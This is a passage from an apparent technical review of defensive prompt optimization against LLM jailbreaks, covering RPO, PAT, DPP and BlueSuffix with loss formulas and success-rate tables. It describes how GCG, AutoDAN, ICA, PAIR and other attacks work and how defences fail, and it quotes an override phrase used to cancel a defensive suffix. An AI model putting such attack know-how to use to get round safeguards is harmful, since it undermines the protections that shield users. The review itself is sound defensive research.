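| From Starling-7B, 20 tokens | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| From Llama-2-7B, 20 tokens | 22% | 0% | 4% |
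| From Llama-2-7B, 40 tokens | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest the same reason, that Llama-2 already resisted some of the jailbreaks in the search. On 50 test requests, the two 20-token suffixes differ by only three successes in the first column and two in the last, which is too few to show that the Starling suffix is better. The table also doesn't show whether the 40-token suffix did better because of its length or because the search happened to go well.

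Running the final version's search on Vicuna-13B, where AIM succeeds on 79% of requests, would test this directly. The program should then select AIM often, at least if its adversarial loss accounts for answers that begin with "AIM:". If the resulting suffix still failed against AIM, the more likely cause would be Vicuna's tendency to follow detailed instructions, which may be too strong for a 20-token suffix to overcome.

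## How does Prompt Adversarial Tuning build helpfulness into the search?

RPO's search uses only harmful requests. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) also uses harmless questions and penalizes a prefix that makes good answers to them less probable. Mo and colleagues say in their conference slides that the prefix should be "transparent to benign input".

### Two strings that take turns

During the search, the model receives the 15-token defensive prefix, then a harmful request, then a 20-token attack string. The program improves both strings by greedy coordinate search. Each of the 100 rounds has two halves:

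1. The program leaves the prefix alone and tests 512 one-token changes to the attack string. It keeps the one with the lowest adversarial loss, added up over 25 harmful requests.
2. It then leaves the attack string alone and tests 512 one-token changes to the prefix. It keeps the one with the lowest combined loss on the 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless questions.

At the end it discards the attack string and returns the prefix.

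RPO generates separate jailbreaks for each request and keeps them fixed for 50 steps, while PAT uses a single attack string for all 25 requests and updates it every round, so the attack is always optimized against a recent version of the defence. PAT also gives the attack string 100 rounds of 512 candidates, the same as the GCG attack in Mo and colleagues' tests, whereas RPO uses shortened GCG runs in its loop. However, PAT's prefix keeps changing while the attack string is being optimized, and the prefix is trained against only one attack string at a time.

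Let s be the prefix, a the attack string, x a harmful request, c a compliant answer and r a refusal, and let q be a harmless question with the answer b. The search is looking for a pair of strings that satisfies both of these conditions:

a* = argmin over a of [−log p(c | s*, x, a)]

s* = argmin over s of [α · (−log p(b | s, q)) + (1 − α) · (−log p(r | s, x, a*))]

The search settles only if the attack and defense strings are each the best reply to the other, and such a pair may not exist. Suppose one prefix stops attack A but not B, and another stops B but not A. The program would then alternate between the two prefixes, and the result would depend on when it stopped. The published algorithm has no protection against this because it doesn't store old attack strings.

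### What alpha does

The first term in the defender's objective is the benign loss, the negative log-probability of a suitable answer to a harmless question. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much this term counts. At 0, the program ignores the harmless questions, and at 1, it selects based only on them.

Here are two candidate prefixes with invented losses. Prefix A makes the model refuse harmful requests reliably but disturbs its other answers, and prefix B is gentler:

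| Prefix | Safe loss | Benign loss | Combined loss, α = 0.2 | Combined loss, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.00 | **0.56** | 1.28 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.88 | **1.04** |

With α = 0.2, the program keeps A, which gives the refusal a probability of 82% and the harmless answer 14%. With α = 0.6, it keeps B, which gives them 45% and 30%. The choice switches from A to B at α ≈ 0.43.

α has no natural value. The formula sums the loss over every token of the answer, so a long answer can weigh more than a short refusal even at α = 0.5. A developer who switched to a dataset with longer answers might have to choose α again.

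Mo and colleagues used the 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless questions with their answers from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions people typed into Bing. In each round, the program draws 25 of the 100 harmless questions.

Ordinary search queries are easy cases because few of them sound dangerous. If a prefix made the model refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, the benign loss would probably not reflect the refusal. A harder set would include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, as JailbreakBench does.

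The benign loss also measures how probable the dataset's wording is, not whether the model's answer is good. For the refusals, Mo and colleagues use the surrogate model's own words. They could also have recorded the model's answers to the harmless questions without the prefix and used those, to measure more directly whether the prefix changes the answers.

In the abstract of an early workshop version, Mo and colleagues report an 80% answer rate on simple benign questions. Unless the undefended models also failed to answer many of these questions, the benign loss reduced over-refusal but was far from eliminating it.

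### The shortlist ignores the harmless questions

In the printed algorithm, the program shortlists tokens by the gradient of the safe loss alone. It uses the benign loss, computed on harmless questions, only later, when it chooses among the 512 candidates it has drawn.

A third prefix, C, might have a safe loss of 0.90 and a benign loss of 0.70. At α = 0.6 its combined loss is 0.78, lower than that of either A or B. But the program never tests C if the token that leads to it isn't among the 256 that look best for refusal at its position. The benign loss only affects the choice among candidates that have already been selected for refusal.

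Including it would be simple. The program could shortlist by the weighted sum of the two gradients:

g(t) = α · g_benign(t) + (1 − α) · g_safe(t)

This would also take little extra compute. Testing 512 candidates on 50 messages already takes 25,600 runs of the model per round, and the extra gradient would need only 25 more forward and backward passes. It is unclear how much the omission matters, since a shortlist of 256 tokens per position is long enough to contain many that barely affect answers to harmless messages.

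However, the printed algorithm isn't a perfect guide to what the program did. Two of its minus signs cancel out, so read literally, it would shortlist the tokens that *raise* the loss. Its nested loops would also update the prefix 15 times per round, while the text describes one update. The missing benign gradient could be another such error.

### Several models at once

Mo and colleagues can also optimize one prefix for several models. The program sums the models' gradients to make the shortlist, then sums their losses to choose from it. The models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into numbered tokens. Otherwise, token 500 would stand for different text in each model and the sums would be meaningless.

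In an early version of the paper, a prefix optimized jointly for Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 11% on the smaller model and from 80% to 2% on the larger one. With a prefix optimized for Vicuna-7B alone, only 1% of GCG attacks succeeded. Sharing a prefix may therefore weaken protection somewhat, although the undefended rates differ slightly between the two experiments and each result seems to come from a single search. Mo and colleagues later used a joint prefix optimized on the two Vicuna models to protect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights they didn't have.

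### Results in the grey-box setting

Mo and colleagues' main tests use the grey-box setting, with a separate prefix for each of two open models from 2023. They prepared the GCG and AutoDAN attacks on the undefended model. Early versions of the paper misleadingly call this setting "white-box", although only the defender has full information. Attackers who adapted to the prefix did considerably better.

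These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% |
| ICA | 56% | 0% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% |
| Average | 70.8% | 1.8% |

The search used only a GCG-style attack string, so the drops for the other four attacks, which use readable prompts, are more interesting.

Two more elaborate defences came fairly close. SafeDecoding, which adjusts the first few tokens of each answer using a second model trained to refuse, had an average ASR of 4.2%. DRO, which tunes continuous vectors, had 10.0%. If Mo and colleagues tried each attack on 100 requests, as the whole-number percentages suggest, 9 of 500 attacks succeeded against the prefix and 21 against SafeDecoding. Another run of the prefix search with different random draws might have closed or widened this gap.

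On Llama-2-7B, the prefix reduced the average from 32.6% to 0.8%, the same as SafeDecoding, and the handwritten reminder reduced it to 1.4%. On the same assumption, that is 4 successful attacks in 500 with the optimized prefix and 7 with the reminder. The search was hardly worth the effort for this model, at least against static attacks.

For Vicuna, the reminder's suspicious figures, identical to the undefended ones, differ from those in the early version:

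| Attack on Vicuna-7B | No defence | Reminder, early version | Reminder, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 48% | 72% |
| ICA | 56% | 57% | 56% |

The final figures are therefore probably a copying error, unless Mo and colleagues changed the reminder and the new one had no effect. The main comparison still holds, because the reminder did far worse than the optimized prefix even in the early figures.

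In the early version, simple handwritten defences did better than the prefix against AutoDAN. In-context defence, which shows the model an example refusal before the user's message, reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna to 0%, compared with 5% for the prefix, but it let through 30% of ICA attacks. On Llama-2, in-context defence and the reminder each held AutoDAN's success rate to 1%, compared with 2% for the prefix, a difference too small to mean much.

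### Prefix length and alpha

Mo and colleagues then repeated the search on Vicuna-7B with different prefix lengths and values of α. They tested each prefix against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and measured helpfulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

Longer prefixes brought the ASR close to zero, possibly because they give the program more positions to change and so more ways to lower the combined loss. Zhou and colleagues' 40-token suffix also did better than their 20-token one on Llama-2. But very long prefixes could lower the exam score. Mo and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens are redundant information that distracts the model from ordinary questions.

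A smaller α gave better protection and lower exam scores. This is expected from the formula, but useful to confirm because the losses are only proxies for what a developer cares about. The result suggests that the benign loss preserves some helpfulness, even though the benign questions are easy and play no part in choosing the shortlist. It also means that comparing two defences by ASR alone is unfair if one could have lowered its ASR by using a smaller α.

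### One attack with harmless questions, or several without?

Zhou and colleagues focused on varying the attacks when developing RPO and used no harmless questions, whereas Mo and colleagues included harmless questions in PAT but put less emphasis on attack variety. These choices might suggest that RPO protects better against unfamiliar jailbreaks and that PAT interferes less with ordinary use.

The results don't support the first half of this. PAIR attacks succeeded 16% of the time against RPO on Vicuna-13B, even though RPO's search included PAIR, but only 1% of the time against PAT on Vicuna-7B, whose search did not. The most likely reason is that Mo and colleagues optimized their prefix on the model they were protecting, while Zhou and colleagues optimized their suffix on Llama-2 and then transferred it to Vicuna. The judges, PAIR settings and model sizes also differed, so the comparison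 is weak evidence about whether including a variety of attacks helps.

A program could combine the two ideas by selecting the worst of several attacks, as RPO does, and adding the benign loss when it chooses a new token. A fair test would run all four combinations on the same model, using one attack or several, with and without harmless questions. Neither team reports such a test.

### A later variant that penalizes compliance

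Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, also combined two losses, but the second one concerns harmful answers instead of harmless questions:

L_total = L_safe − α · log(L_adv)

The adversarial loss is high when a compliant answer is unlikely, so subtracting its logarithm rewards a suffix for making compliance less likely. The search has no benign loss, and Kim and colleagues checked answer quality only afterward, for instance with a truthfulness test.

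Kim and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the second term has almost no effect. Suppose a suffix cuts the probability of the compliant answer from 90% to 0.7%. The adversarial loss rises from about 0.1 to 5, but this improves the total loss by only 0.01 · 4.9 ≈ 0.05. Raising the probability of the refusal from 50% to about 52.5% would improve it just as much. They say they found this value of α by trial, but they show no results for other values or for the safe loss alone.

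Their search has other differences. It starts from "begincontent: As an AI model", which already resembles the opening of a refusal, and it accepts a new suffix only if the loss falls. It uses 400 AdvBench requests and no jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues ran it on two very small models, OpenELM-270M and Llama-3.2-1B, because they had only two consumer graphics cards, and then added the suffixes to prompts for larger models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 served as judges:

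| Protected model | No suffix (GPT-4 / GPT-3.5) | Suffix from OpenELM-270M | Suffix from Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 18% / 56% | 14% / 50% | 10% / 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% / 59% | 2% / 53% | 10% / 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% / 53% | 6% / 11% | 3% / 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% / 31% | 1% / 15% | 2% / 22% |

Kim and colleagues summarize this as an average reduction of 11%, by which they mean 11 percentage points, averaged over both judges and both suffixes. That reduction is a little over a third of the original rate.

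The two judges' ratings differ so much that it is hard to say how well the suffixes work. With the OpenELM suffix, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 2% of requests according to GPT-4 and 53% according to GPT-3.5. The undefended figures for Llama-2-7B are also surprisingly high for plain requests, given that this model resisted most of the real jailbreaks in JailbreakBench. Kim and colleagues describe no separate set of test requests, so the suffixes may have been tested on the same requests used in the search, which would give them an advantage. They also did not test the starting text on its own, so some of the improvement may come from the words "As an AI model" rather than the optimization.

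## How can readable defensive text be found?

Greedy coordinate search usually produces gibberish. To produce readable text, a program needs edits that turn one sentence into another, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Xiong and colleagues used this idea to build Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), adapting the search from AutoDAN, an attack that also produces readable text.

### What the search rewards

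DPP gives each candidate suffix d a score:

S(d) = α · log p(r | x, d) + β · log p(h | q, d)

Here x is a harmful request, r a refusal, q a harmless question and h a helpful answer to it. Higher scores are better, and the highest possible score is 0. The score is the negative of the combined loss from Prompt Adversarial Tuning, with two separate weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects which candidate scores highest.

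Xiong and colleagues used very different ratios for their two models, both from 2023. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they set α = 1 and β = 10. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that refuses much less readily, they set α = 10 and β = 1. Two candidates with invented numbers show how much this matters:

| Candidate | log p(refusal) | log p(helpful answer) | Score, Llama-2 weights | Score, Mistral weights |
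|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −40 | −400.5 | **−45** |
| B | −3.0 | −38 | **−383** | −68 |

Candidate A gives the refusal a probability of 61% and candidate B only 5%. With the Llama-2 weights, the program keeps B because it makes the helpful answer slightly more probable. The search on Llama-2 was therefore largely a search for text that doesn't disrupt good answers. This is less risky than it seems, because the target refusals were Llama-2's own answers to the harmful requests, so the model probably assigned them a high probability from the start.

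The search used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. In Xiong and colleagues' formula, x is a jailbroken request, but the dataset they describe contains plain requests. If the description is right, the search used no jailbreaks, so none of the attacks in the later tests had been used to optimize the suffix. The search and the tests may still have shared some harmful requests, because both sets came from AdvBench and the paper doesn't mention keeping them apart.

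### Breeding sentences

The search is a genetic algorithm that works on two levels, words and whole sentences:

1. A person writes a first version of the suffix, the prototype.
2. GPT-4 rewrites the prototype several times without changing its meaning or length. These versions form the starting population.
3. The program scores each candidate on one harmful request and one harmless question. It keeps the top 10% as they are and picks parents from the high scorers.
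4. It replaces words in the candidates with synonyms, guided by a score for each word.
5. After five rounds of this, it does one round with larger pieces. It swaps segments between pairs of parents with a probability of 50% and has GPT-4 revise a candidate with a probability of 1%.
6. After 100 such cycles, it moves on to the next request and question and takes the population along.

The word scores in step 4 come from the candidates. Suppose the population contains three sentences with these invented scores:

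| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer with caution. | −4 |
| Reply with care. | −5 |
| Reply with caution. | −9 |

A word gets the average score of the candidates that contain it, so "answer" gets −4, "reply" −7, "care" −5 and "caution" −6.5. The program also averages in the word's score from earlier rounds. The two best words form "Answer with care", which isn't in the population yet. Like the gradient in greedy coordinate search, word scores are only a guide to what to try next, since a word may score well just because the rest of its sentence is good.

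Read literally, the printed algorithm favors worse synonyms at this step. It accepts a synonym with a probability equal to its share of the total word score. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, which are negative, so the worst words have the largest shares. Between "answer" and "reply", the worse word, "reply", would have a probability of 7/11, or 64%. Selection would still remove many of the resulting bad candidates, so the search could succeed, but more slowly. The actual program may convert the scores first.

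Another weakness is that the program works through its data one pair at a time, while RPO and PAT add up the losses over 25 or more messages before choosing a token. A candidate that happens to suit the last pair could displace one that did better on all the earlier ones. The algorithm ends by selecting the best suffix in the population but doesn't specify which data to use for that choice.

Xiong and colleagues list DPP as a gradient-based search in a table comparing defences. This appears to be a mistake, because none of the steps above uses a gradient. The program needs only the probability the model gives to a given answer, so a developer could in principle run it on a model with secret weights if the model's owner made those probabilities available.

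### The sentences it found

The best suffix for Llama-2 was the one in the wine-stain example, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." For Mistral, it was:

> Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components.

Xiong and colleagues list two more Llama-2 suffixes that started from different prototypes. One tells the model to ignore earlier rules if they are harmful and otherwise to "provide a thorough and precise answer to each consultative question". The other is the near-paraphrase of Self-Reminder: "Remember, you must stay alert, Llama-2, and avoid producing harmful or misleading content!"

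The odd vocabulary probably comes from the synonym step. "Kindly furnish" looks like a replacement for "please provide", and "defective components" may once have been "harmful content". Each replacement can be found in a thesaurus, but several together change the meaning of the sentence. Taken literally, the Mistral suffix is an instruction to apologize to someone with a broken part, which has no bearing on a request for a weapon.

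Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between the two best suffixes to Mistral's weaker safety training. They suggest that a gentle reminder is enough for Llama-2, while Mistral needs an explicit instruction to refuse. This may be true, but they also changed how much the search weighted helpfulness relative to refusal. A search that counts helpfulness ten times as much as refusal would probably favour a polite request for a thorough answer, and one with the opposite weights would probably favour an instruction to apologise. Running both searches with the same weights would separate the two explanations.

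Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a poor prototype leads to a poor suffix. The first version of their paper doesn't print the prototypes, but the suffixes contain some clues about them. The phrase "thorough and precise" also occurs in Goal Prioritization, and the third suffix keeps the structure of Self-Reminder. Without test results for the prototypes themselves, it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from them and how much the search added.

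### Is a fluent suffix an interpretable one?

Xiong and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, using GPT-4's probabilities for the n tokens of each text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 25.65 |
| Goal Prioritization | 40.65 |
| DPP suffix | 56.57 |
| Self-Reminder | 298.39 |
| RPO suffix | 8,780.94 |

Predicting the next token was on average about as hard as guessing among 57 equally likely options for the DPP suffix, and among almost 8,800 for the RPO suffix. DPP clearly produces more natural text, so a developer can at least read the suffix and notice a phrase like "defective components".

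But perplexity is a poor measure of whether people can understand a text. Self-Reminder is the plainest instruction in the table, yet its perplexity is five times that of the DPP suffix. Perhaps GPT-4 assigned a low probability to the phrase "a responsible Llama-2". Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because their first tokens are hard to predict with so little context.

Readers also can't tell from a fluent sentence why it works. Anyone who read the Llama-2 suffix without knowing the test results would probably expect it to make the model more compliant. A developer could test whether the meaning matters by changing "defective components" to "harmful requests" and repeating the attacks. If the corrected sentence protected Mistral just as well, the developer could have written it without a search.

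Xiong and colleagues called the defence "Robust and Interpretable" in the title of the first version. In the published version (Findings of ACL 2025), they changed this to "Robust and Generalizable" and removed the word "interpretable" from the abstract.

### Results against static attacks

The first version of the paper has these attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Defence | Base64 | ICA | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average |
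|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 69% | 64% | 55% | 10% | 12% | 51.5% |
| RPO | 0% | 42% | 28% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 16.8% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% | 2% | 52% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 3% | 29% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 6.3% |
| DPP | 1% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3.8% |

The undefended rates are high partly because Xiong and colleagues removed Llama-2's default system prompt. With that prompt in place, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests instead of 55%.

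DPP's lead over Self-Reminder depends entirely on ICA, an attack that gives the model made-up examples of compliance. Without ICA, the average ASR would be 1.8% for Self-Reminder and 4.6% for DPP. Self-Reminder's one handwritten sentence did about as well as DPP's optimized suffix on this model, and better against AutoDAN. The other two DPP suffixes averaged 4.3% and 2.5%, so the supposedly best suffix did not have the lowest ASR. It was presumably preferred because it interfered least with ordinary answers.

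Xiong and colleagues also ran the search for prefixes, with three starting texts for each position. GCG succeeded on an average of 13% of requests with the prefixes and 6% with the suffixes.

On Mistral the differences between defences are much larger:

| Defence | Base64 | ICA | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
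| Default system prompt | 74% | 47% | 97% | 30% | 50% | 18% | 52.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 55% | 27% | 88% | 51% | 42% | 26% | 48.2% |
| DRO | 56% | 8% | 76% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 28.3% |
| Goal Prioritization | 3% | 44% | 39% | 3% | 30% | 14% | 22.2% |
| DPP | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2.0% |

The drop from 98.5% to 2.0% is hard to trust because Xiong and colleagues judged responses by phrase matching. Their phrase list for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP includes "I'm sorry", and the Mistral suffix contains an instruction to use those exact words.

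A simple control to show how serious the problem is would be to tell Mistral to begin every answer with "I'm sorry" and then help with whatever the user wants. The instruction would offer no protection, but this judge might give it an ASR close to zero. The Llama-2 results are less affected because the suffix there doesn't mention an apology.

The phrase list also includes "never", "is not" and "cannot", which occur in plenty of helpful answers. An undefended rate of 100% for PAIR and TAP would mean that none of the 50 answers to either attack contained any of these phrases. More likely, the program checked only a short opening or used a different rule for these attacks. If it checked only the opening, an apology there would be enough to count the attack as failed.

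The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Self-Reminder. The version that Xiong and colleagues used with Mistral addressed the model as "a responsible ChatGPT".

RPO is missing from the Mistral tests because it did poorly on Starling-7B, another model with weak safety training. Xiong and colleagues tested the suffix that Zhou and colleagues had released for that model. With the suffix, GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, and AutoDAN's from 99% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues had reported a drop from 86% to 4% for GCG. Phrase matching may explain some of the gap, since it counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, while Zhou and colleagues had people judge the answers. The gap is still so large that the original result needs an independent check with a better judge.

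### Several texts instead of one

In *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, Hsu, Su and Chen (2025) searched for a set of defence prompts rather than a single suffix that has to work for every message. The paper is mainly about an attack, which they adapted into a defence called DUMP. A language model proposes the next tokens for each prompt, and the program keeps the continuation with the lowest average loss on a batch of examples. For the defence, the examples are jailbreaks that AutoDAN has already produced.

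The results on separate test requests were modest:

| Defence against AutoDAN | Vicuna-7B, phrases | Vicuna-7B, Llama Guard | Mistral-7B, phrases | Mistral-7B, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 100% | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| DUMP | 64% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

This is disappointing for a defence fitted to the same attack it was tested on. DPP's search apparently included no jailbreaks, yet its reported ASR against AutoDAN on Mistral was only 3%. Phrase matching may make DPP look better than it is, and the two teams' setups differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they make it doubtful that adding more prompts is enough. Hsu and colleagues also say little about how a developer would choose a prompt for a new message.

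### A new text for every message

In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) avoided this choice by having a small language model write a suffix for each message. They wanted to protect vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An attacker can hide a jailbreak in an image by changing its pixels slightly, or split a harmful request between the image and the text.

BlueSuffix has three parts. The first adds noise to the image, then removes the noise with an image-generation model, which tends to destroy carefully computed pixel changes. The second uses GPT-4o to rewrite the user's text. The third is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that reads the rewritten text and adds a suffix.

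Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning. It writes a suffix, the protected model answers, and a judge (GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B) awards 1 point for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The training maximizes

E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the original GPT-2. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart. Suppose β = 0.1. A generator that obtains harmless answers 95% of the time with a divergence of 3 scores 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. One that obtains them 85% of the time with a divergence of 0.5 scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so the training prefers it. This discourages GPT-2 from repeating one strange string that happens to work.

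The reward has an advantage over the safe loss because it depends on the whole answer, not just a chosen refusal. An apology followed by harmful instructions should get no reward, provided the judge detects the harm. Zhao and colleagues also don't need the protected model's weights or probabilities. But generating and judging a full answer for every suffix is slow, and the reward has no separate term for helpfulness. A generator that made the model refuse everything would lose reward only through the divergence penalty.

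Zhao and colleagues report that BlueSuffix reduced the ASR of a leading attack by about 70% on open models and about 50% on a commercial one, Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures are for all three parts together, so the reduction can't all be credited to the suffix. GPT-2 also never receives the image as input. The image affects the reward during training, but afterwards two messages with the same text and different images are equally likely to get any particular suffix.

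A more recent method uses a vector instead of text. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) feed signals from the protected model's middle layers to a small neural network. The network computes a defensive vector for each message and inserts it into a later layer, without changing the model's weights. Obidov and colleagues report clear gains over fixed optimized prompts, especially on models with weak safety training and on harmless questions that sound suspicious. However, nobody can read the defence, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

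### An optimized suffix against a handwritten one

In *UniGuard*, Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024) returned to fixed defences and compared an optimized suffix directly with a handwritten sentence. Their defence for vision-language models adds one fixed pattern of noise to every image and one suffix to every text. The search lowers the probability of 574 harmful strings from AdvBench and does not optimize towards a target refusal. The program can optimize the noise by ordinary gradient descent. With the noise in place, it then optimizes the suffix, starting from random tokens and using a gradient-based token search similar to AutoPrompt.

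The handwritten alternative reads "DO NOT include harmful content in your response". Oh and colleagues tested both on LLaVA 1.5, an open model, with an adversarial image and text prompts that tend to elicit offensive language:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.61% |
| Handwritten sentence alone | 67.36% |
| Optimized suffix (16 tokens) alone | 56.21% |
| Slight blurring of the image | 39.03% |
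| Image noise alone | 38.78% |
| Image noise and handwritten sentence | 25.69% |
| Image noise and optimized suffix | 25.17% |

On its own, the optimized suffix was 11 percentage points better than the handwritten sentence. With the image noise added, the advantage shrank to half a point. The optimized noise alone was hardly better than blurring the image slightly, which requires no search. The table would have been more useful if it had included blurring combined with the handwritten sentence, since neither requires a search.

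The judge in this experiment was Perspective, a service that rates text for qualities such as toxicity, threats and profanity. It would not flag a politely worded recipe for poison, so the results measure offensive language more than dangerous help.

Oh and colleagues found that the optimized suffix also made the model's answers less fluent. They suspect that its ungrammatical tokens cause harmless but unexpected replies. They recommend the optimized suffix for stricter security and the handwritten sentence for developers who care more about fluency and limiting computation.

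## Why would a few added tokens make a model refuse?

Adding a polite request for a thorough answer, an order to apologise or a string of gibberish has made a model refuse more jailbroken requests, though these additions have little in common. There are three main explanations.

The suffix may strengthen the tendency to refuse that the model learned in safety training, so that "I'm sorry" becomes a more likely opening than "Sure" where the two were close. It may disrupt the attack, since some jailbreaks depend on exact wording or on coming right before the answer. Or it may be an instruction to refuse, which the model follows like any other instruction.

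More than one of these can be true of the same string, but they predict different results:

| Test | Stronger habit | Disrupted attack | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of equal length | Little effect | Similar protection | Little effect |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | More refusals | No change | More refusals |
| Model that rarely refuses | Little effect | Little effect | Works if the model follows instructions |
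| Attack re-optimized with the string in place | Some protection remains | Most protection disappears | Some protection remains |

Disruption also relies on safety training, because disrupting an attack leads to a refusal only if the model would have refused the bare request. A string's having little effect on a model with poor safety training is therefore consistent with both of the first two columns.

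### A stronger refusal habit

Zhou and colleagues favour this explanation because their search took about one-eighth of the computation needed to find an attack suffix, and because their suffix caused no unnecessary refusals. But they did not examine the model's internals, and their search may have taken less computation because they used a smaller batch.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive to the suffix, which barely helped against the AIM role-play template. Yet on the same model, the suffix worked well against PAIR and GCG. On Qwen, an open Alibaba model that they count as safety-trained, the suffix reduced AIM's success rate only from 58% to 45%, but reduced PAIR's from 68% to 4%. The weak results against AIM therefore seem to have more to do with the template than with Vicuna.

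Plain harmful requests are a better test because they contain no attack to disrupt. The suffixes by Kim and colleagues reduced harmful answers to such requests, but the two judges gave different estimates of the reduction, and the starting text may have caused part of it.

Even Vicuna has a tendency to refuse that can be strengthened. In *Prefix Guidance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) forced its answers to begin with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and let the model continue. In their example, the model called a harmful request unethical and illegal, but refused a harmless one about fitness with the made-up excuse that a list was incomplete. Their defence detects this difference with a small classifier that reads the 50 tokens after the forced opening. If the excuse looks made up, the program runs the request again without that opening.

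For each model, Zhao and colleagues chose the opening that best separated harmful from harmless requests. For Llama-2 this was the single word "I", and for Guanaco, another open model, it was "I'm sorry, but I cannot encourage anyone to". Since they weren't selecting the shortest opening that led to a refusal, the difference in length doesn't show that some models need a longer opening than others to refuse.

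### A disrupted attack

Small changes to a GCG string usually stop it from working. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters equal to 10% of the string's length, or overwriting a stretch of that size, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-13B, every defence that altered the prompt, including adding worked examples, kept GCG's success rate at 4% or less, but none kept AIM's that low. RPO's perfect score against GCG is therefore weak evidence that the content of its suffix matters.

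However, a defensive string may not be enough to stop an attack, because it changes only the text around the attack string, while random changes and rephrasing damage the attack string itself. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a toy test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". A handwritten system prompt forbidding the word stopped 86.3% of replayed attack suffixes on Llama-2-chat, but almost none on Vicuna or an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama.

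The attacks survived an added sentence on two of three models. This result is equally hard to reconcile with the explanation that the added tokens act as an instruction, because the sentence stated the rule outright. Re-optimizing the attack suffixes with the system prompt in place removed nearly all the protection on Llama-2-chat too.

Some GCG suffixes also work with requests they were not made for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports results for 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single request to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Most succeeded on at least 2% of 741 harmful requests. Although 2% is a low threshold, a suffix that works after a different request can't depend on every word around it.

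Disrupting the attack prompt may explain some of the protection against ICA, which shows the model invented examples of compliance. In the static test, the defensive text appeared only with the real request, so it broke the pattern of the examples. Xiong and colleagues then added it to the examples too. On Llama-2, ICA's success rate rose from 0% to 16% against their own suffix and from 2% to 66% against Goal Prioritization. Either much of the original protection came from breaking the pattern, or the new examples taught the model to ignore the defensive text.

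The Base64 results, which appear to support disruption strongly, may be an artefact of how attacks were scored. Adding gibberish, a reminder, a long set of instructions or a polite request nearly stopped the attack on Llama-2. A model this small may not decode Base64 reliably, and phrase matching counts a confused reply as a successful attack unless it contains an apology. Any added text may have simply changed "This looks like an encoded message" to "I'm sorry, I don't understand", without preventing any harmful output.

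### An instruction to refuse

The Mistral suffix fits this explanation best, since it tells the model to begin with "I'm sorry". But plainer safety instructions did much worse on Mistral. The main difference may be that the suffix dictates the opening words. Those words could steer the rest of the answer, as in Prefix Guidance, but they also satisfy a judge that checks for apologies.

An attacker should be able to cancel an ordinary instruction with another one. Xiong and colleagues tested this by placing "Ignore all the following instructions" before the suffix. On Mistral, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded with the suffix, compared with 12% with Self-Reminder. This suggests that the suffix is hard to cancel, but they don't report how many of these requests succeed without a defence, so many might have failed anyway.

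The explanation fits Llama-2 badly. The polite suffix had an average ASR close to those of the two suffixes that mention harm, but the results differed by attack. The polite suffix let through 10% of AutoDAN attacks and no ICA attacks, while the two that mention harm let through 1% and 0% of AutoDAN attacks and 17% and 9% of ICA attacks. The wording therefore matters, but mentioning harm doesn't improve protection against every attack.

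### Before or after the message

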